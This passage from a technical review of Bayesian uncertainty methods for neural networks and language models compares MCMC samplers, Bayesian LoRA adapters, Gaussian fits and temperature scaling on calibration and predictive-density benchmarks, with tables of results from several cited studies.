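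The table gives the perplexity at each sampler's best step size. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log predictive density per character, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely characters.

| Sampler | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble of four | Four chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGHMC | 5.07 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.26 |
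| SMILE | 5.03 | 4.84 | 4.43 | 4.30 |
| pSMILE | 5.04 | 4.78 | 4.45 | 4.30 |

SGHMC, the oldest of the three methods, did best, raising the log predictive density by 0.174 per character compared with a single network. Sampling accounts for 42% of that gain if it is added before ensembling and 24% if it is added after, which is similar to the result on CIFAR-10.

The newer samplers, SMILE and pSMILE, were less sensitive to the step size than SGHMC. When SGHMC ran at ten times its best step size, its perplexity rose to 10.9 and its accuracy fell from 56% to 15%. SMILE's perplexity at that step size was 4.85, worse than the deep ensemble's, while pSMILE still matched the ensemble. Sampling took about 2.6 times as long as training. The test included no separate measure of calibration.

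This may be the largest published run that sampled every weight of a language model. Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from 2024, has about 740 times as many weights.

### Storing and running many copies

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so 100 posterior samples take up 14 terabytes. A large developer can easily store that much, but running the samples is harder. At two operations per weight, processing one token takes $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations with one copy and $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ with 100, as many as a single model with 7 trillion weights would need.

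The 100 copies also have to generate text in step, because the Bayesian model average for each token needs the probabilities from all of them, and none can start on the next token until the average has determined the current one. Keeping all the copies loaded would take at least 175 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Letting each copy generate its own answer and comparing the answers afterwards means the copies don't have to wait for each other, but it doesn't reduce the computation.

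### Making only an adapter or the last layer random

A LoRA adapter avoids the storage problem. It leaves a layer's pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and the rank $r$ is small, often 8. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over $A$, $B$ or both. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, trained about 4.9 million weights for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. A hundred samples of an adapter that size take up about 1 gigabyte, alongside one shared copy of the model.

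Sampling adapters saves less computation than sampling only the last layer. With last-layer sampling, the frozen layers run once and only the last layer runs again for each sample. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so each sample needs its own forward pass through the whole model. Training also has to pass gradients back through the frozen layers, and skipping the frozen weights' own gradients saves only about a third of the work.

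An adapter's posterior can also be hard to sample. Multiplying $B$ by any invertible $r \times r$ matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged, so at rank 8 each adapted layer has 64 directions along which the likelihood is flat. Like the rescaling directions of ReLU networks, these can produce curved valleys.

### Whether a few random weights are enough

Sharma and colleagues argue that a network needs very few random numbers to represent any predictive distribution. They start from the fact that any random outcome $y$ that depends on an input $x$ can be written as

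$$y = f(\eta, x),$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise independent of $x$. For example, if $y$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $x$, then $f(\eta, x) = x\,\Phi(\eta)$ works, because $\Phi(\eta)$ is uniform between 0 and 1. A wide enough ordinary network can approximate any continuous $f$. If a few random biases in an early layer supply the noise, the network's output has approximately the right distribution. An outcome with $n$ dimensions needs only $n$ random biases.

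The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that a posterior over the biases would give sensible uncertainty. Which layers contain the random weights also matters. If only the last layer of a regression network has random weights, and they are Gaussian, the prediction is always Gaussian.

For classifiers, the argument gives no reason to make any weights random, since an ordinary network can already output any class probabilities, as Sharma and colleagues point out. This includes language models, which are classifiers over the next token. However, random weights add disagreement between samples, which the class probabilities alone do not show.

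Their experiments support partial randomness on practical grounds. In small regression problems, they ran HMC on a growing share of the weights, starting with the largest. Predictions improved at first and then levelled off. When the test data came from a gap in the training inputs, making more weights random eventually made predictions worse. They also applied variational inference to a large image classifier on CIFAR-10. The log predictive density was best, at −0.168, with only the last block and output layer random, compared with −0.187 with no weights random and −0.214 with all of them random. These partly random networks do not approximate the full posterior, and Sharma and colleagues judge them only by their predictions.

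### Chains on one block of Llama 3

*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2025) introduces a software library. The researchers used it to sample 218 million of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3. They describe these weights as the last attention layer, but the number matches the model's whole last block, including its feed-forward part. They ran ten SGHMC chains in parallel on science textbooks and compared them with one model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

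The models supplied the missing last word of 100 scientific statements, first in English and then in Samoan, which was not in the fine-tuning data. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen English one.

| Model | Uncertainty score | AUROC | Log predictive density, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Total entropy | 0.62 | −4.68 |
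| Ordinary fine-tuning | Total entropy | 0.80 | −4.20 |
| Ten SGHMC chains | Total entropy | 0.90 | −4.40 |
| Ten SGHMC chains | Disagreement | 0.95 | −4.40 |

Disagreement between the chains was the best signal of unfamiliar text, as the theory of epistemic uncertainty predicts. But the chains were worse at the task, giving the correct English word about 18% less probability (as a geometric mean) than the fine-tuned model. The table has no deep ensemble of ten networks, so the better detection may come from having ten networks rather than from sampling. Duffield and colleagues report that a single long chain brought no such improvement and suspect that it stayed in one mode. They did not measure the ECE.

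### Chains on the last layer of RoBERTa

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, sampled only the output layer of RoBERTa, an older language model with about 125 million weights. The layer has 21,532 weights and sorts Reddit comments into 28 emotions. They used SGLD with a cyclical step size and kept 30 samples.

With the annotators' majority vote as the training label, the sampler was worse calibrated than an ordinary output layer, with an ECE of 0.248 compared with 0.061. Inoshita and Ueno attribute this to spread-out predictions that reflect how much the annotators disagree. But their temperature-scaling results suggest the predictions were too confident rather than too spread out, because the best temperature for the sampler was 2.75, and a temperature above 1 flattens predictions.

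When Inoshita and Ueno trained on the full distribution of votes, the sampler's predictions were closer to that distribution than a deep ensemble's, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.490 compared with 0.527. Temperature scaling lowered the ensemble's divergence to 0.470, which eliminated the sampler's advantage. The sampler was slightly better at detecting its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.698 compared with at most 0.683 for the other methods.

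The experiment does not show whether the posterior or the sampler caused the overconfidence. The prior gave every weight a standard deviation of 100, which permits very confident predictions, but mini-batch noise and gradient clipping also distort the samples. Exact HMC could show which was responsible. With the rest of the model frozen, the output layer is a logistic regression, so its posterior is log-concave and has a single mode. The frozen features need computing only once. Even at 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample, as in the CIFAR-10 run, one sample would take about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which one graphics processor could do in a few minutes at most.

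### Gaussian fits to adapters

Most Bayesian adapter methods do not run a Markov chain. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, provide a benchmark with nine methods, and none of them does. Four fit a Gaussian:

- Laplace takes its shape from the curvature of the loss around a trained adapter.
- TFB centres it on a trained adapter and searches for a single width.
- BLoB learns a mean and a width for every entry of $A$ during training and keeps $B$ fixed once trained.
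- ScalaBL does the same for just $r$ numbers per layer, placed between $B$ and $A$.

The other five are ordinary fine-tuning with and without weight decay, temperature scaling, dropout at prediction time and deep ensembles.

Sampling the posterior and fitting a Gaussian to it can lead to different conclusions about it. When Duffield and colleagues classified film reviews with a 2.7-million-weight network, Gaussian fits predicted much better at temperatures below 1 than at 1, while SGHMC showed only a mild cold posterior effect. The two methods may also differ in this way on adapters.

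Sahin, Kaya and colleagues come closer to sampling in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026). They found that an adapter's mini-batch gradients occasionally have very large errors. To limit the effect of one bad batch, their method takes the geometric median of three mini-batch gradients as a centre, then adds the difference between a fourth gradient and that centre, clipped to a maximum length.

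Their theory covers a Langevin sampler with a carefully chosen step size. It bounds the Fisher information, which can be small even when the chain gives separate modes the wrong weights. The theorems don't cover the version they used for language models, which replaces the step-size rule with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and adds Gaussian noise after each update.

They compared it with plain SGLD and the benchmark's nine methods. In the text task, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, answered four-choice science questions from OpenBookQA. In the image task, a related vision model answered yes/no questions about medical scans from the SLAKE data set. The table gives averages over four runs for most of the methods. LPD stands for log predictive density.

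| Method | Type | OpenBookQA: accuracy | ECE | LPD | SLAKE: accuracy | ECE | LPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | One adapter | 91.4% | 0.070 | −0.617 | 89.2% | 0.103 | −1.070 |
| Temperature scaling | One adapter | 91.4% | 0.031 | −0.293 | 89.2% | 0.036 | −0.278 |
| Deep ensemble | Ten adapters | 91.6% | 0.058 | −0.459 | 90.0% | 0.084 | −0.660 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | 91.9% | 0.093 | −0.317 | 89.4% | 0.066 | −0.283 |
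| BLoB | Gaussian | 90.8% | 0.028 | −0.299 | 88.9% | 0.021 | −0.242 |
| ScalaBL | Gaussian | 90.9% | 0.035 | −0.285 | 89.2% | 0.035 | −0.254 |
| SGLD | Sampler | 86.7% | 0.045 | −0.370 | 89.9% | 0.059 | −0.289 |
| Robust AdamW with noise | Approximate sampler | 92.1% | 0.030 | −0.264 | 90.6% | 0.051 | −0.254 |

The robust method had the best accuracy on both tasks and the best log predictive density on OpenBookQA. BLoB, a Gaussian fit, had the lowest ECE on both. Plain SGLD lost almost five percentage points of accuracy on OpenBookQA. The test sets have only 500 and 355 questions. The robust method's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on OpenBookQA is about three questions, well within the sampling error of 1.2 percentage points.

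### Bayesian-LoRA and the largest models

Lin and colleagues applied a Bayesian adapter to the largest models, up to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Their method generates $A$ and $B$ from small random matrices. A normalizing flow, which is a learned invertible transformation, changes the distribution of those matrices from a Gaussian into a more flexible one. The method fits this distribution during training, so it is variational inference rather than sampling from the posterior.

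The largest cut in ECE reported in the abstract, 84%, comes from one small data set of two-choice questions, WinoGrande-S, where ECE fell from 0.308 with ordinary LoRA to 0.049 with Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling reached 0.128 and Laplace 0.078. However, Bayesian-LoRA's log predictive density on the same questions was −0.79, worse than temperature scaling's −0.68 and the −0.69 from giving both answers equal probability. It must have given some correct answers very low probabilities. Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy on five of the six data sets, but Laplace had a lower ECE on four.

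The source of the improvement is also unclear. Lin and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less confident and so affects calibration by itself. Removing the normalizing flow raised the ECE on OpenBookQA only from 0.057 to 0.058, although accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points.

On competition mathematics problems, Bayesian-LoRA had the best calibration of the methods tested:

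| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | LPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 0.122 | −2.165 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Temperature scaling | 49.9% | 0.107 | −1.960 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Laplace | 49.8% | 0.071 | −0.810 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1% | 0.058 | −0.513 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.8% | 0.090 | −1.096 |
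| Qwen3, 30 billion | Temperature scaling | 61.7% | 0.089 | −1.021 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | Laplace | 61.8% | 0.071 | −0.904 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | Bayesian-LoRA | 61.9% | 0.063 | −0.721 |

This is the clearest case in which a distribution over an adapter beat temperature scaling. The ECE and log predictive density are for the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, so they don't directly measure whether its confidence in the final answer was justified. The gain was small on Wikipedia text, where the log predictive density per token rose from −1.75 to −1.66.

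Training took about 1.2 times as long as for ordinary LoRA, and prediction with four samples took about 2.8 times as long. Users who don't need a confidence estimate can run the model once with the average adapter, which takes no longer than ordinary LoRA.

### Small data sets and unfamiliar questions

Samplawski and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks could hardly show a benefit from Bayesian adapters, because fine-tuning barely improves the model on several popular question sets. On ARC-Challenge, for example, accuracy rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On such sets, a Bayesian adapter mostly uses a lot of computation to recalibrate answers the model could already give before fine-tuning.

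They therefore added tasks with more to learn. In one, the model works out the output of a logic circuit, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. They also varied the amount of WinoGrande training data. Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores on small training sets, but the difference disappeared as the sets grew.

Another test used uncertainty to decide which examples to label. The model started with ten labelled plots of mathematical functions and repeatedly requested labels for ten more. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a better log predictive density than ordinary fine-tuning. This result may not generalise. Inoshita and Ueno also picked examples by disagreement between samples, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 30%, compared with about 46% for picking at random. They think this happened because the selection concentrated on the many rare emotions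 in the data.

Lin and colleagues used adapters to fine-tune Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, then tested it on four-choice exam questions in different subjects (computer science, engineering, law and health). The table averages their results over the four subjects.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | LPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.2% | 0.355 | −2.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 43.3% | 0.182 | −1.41 |
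| Laplace | 42.7% | 0.172 | −1.39 |
| BLoB | 42.9% | 0.192 | −1.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 43.1% | 0.152 | −1.28 |

Bayesian-LoRA was best on ECE and log predictive density, but none of the methods was well calibrated. A model that gave each of the four answers a probability of 25% would have a log predictive density of −1.39. Only Bayesian-LoRA scored clearly higher than that, although all the methods were far more accurate than guessing.

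### What an adapter posterior leaves out

An adapter posterior treats the pretrained weights as if they were known exactly. The chain rule for mutual information shows what this omits. With $\Delta$ for the adapter's weights, the disagreement term in the entropy formula splits into

$$I(y;\, W_0, \Delta \mid x, D) = I(y;\, W_0 \mid x, D) + I(y;\, \Delta \mid W_0, x, D).$$

The first term is uncertainty about the pretrained weights. An adapter method sets it to zero and evaluates the second term at a single value of $W_0$.

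Suppose a model learned a false drug interaction in pretraining, and the fine-tuning data never mention the drug. Every sampled adapter modifies the same frozen network, so the samples may all repeat the false claim with high confidence. Another pretraining run, with different data or a different random start, might have produced a network that gave a different answer. Detecting this kind of error requires several pretrained models, not just more adapter samples.

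The adapter's uncertainty can also be misleading, because its weights follow the prior in directions that the fine-tuning data don't constrain, just like the weights attached to dead pixels. On questions unlike the fine-tuning data, how much the sampled adapters disagree then depends largely on how wide the developer made the prior. They can disagree strongly even on questions that the pretrained model answered reliably.

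### Calibration without a posterior

Temperature scaling achieves most of what the adapter methods do on familiar questions. In Sahin and colleagues' comparison, its gain in log predictive density over ordinary fine-tuning was 92% of the best method's on OpenBookQA and 96% on SLAKE. It needs a few hundred held-out examples, but only one forward pass instead of ten. Samplawski and colleagues recommend it to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier. They also found it competitive when they added heavy noise to the SLAKE scans. But it did little on the mathematics problems, and neither Sahin and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report results from applying it to the Bayesian averages as well.

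The simplest option is to use the model's token probabilities directly. The rows for ordinary fine-tuning report the results of doing this on multiple-choice questions, and they are among the worst in every table. Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated and that fine-tuning makes them overconfident. The benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues supports only the claim about fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but lowered the log predictive density from −1.66 to −2.61. The value before fine-tuning was already far worse than the score from assigning each of the two answers a probability of 50%.

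Two other methods need no access to the model's weights or probabilities, so they also work on models available only through a company's service. One asks the model how confident it is, which takes only a few extra tokens. The other has it answer the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. Measuring agreement suits free-form answers, because the same answer can be worded many ways and the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence. Samplawski and colleagues call such methods the most popular and often effective, but neither their benchmark nor the other adapter experiments include them, so whether a Bayesian adapter works better than these methods remains untested.

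Ten repeated answers require about as much computation as one answer from each of ten sampled adapters. Repeated answers show only how varied one network's output is. If the network gives a particular false answer with probability 0.95, all ten answers will be that one about 60% of the time. Sampled adapters can do better if the fine-tuning data don't determine the answer, but both methods miss errors that the frozen weights consistently cause.
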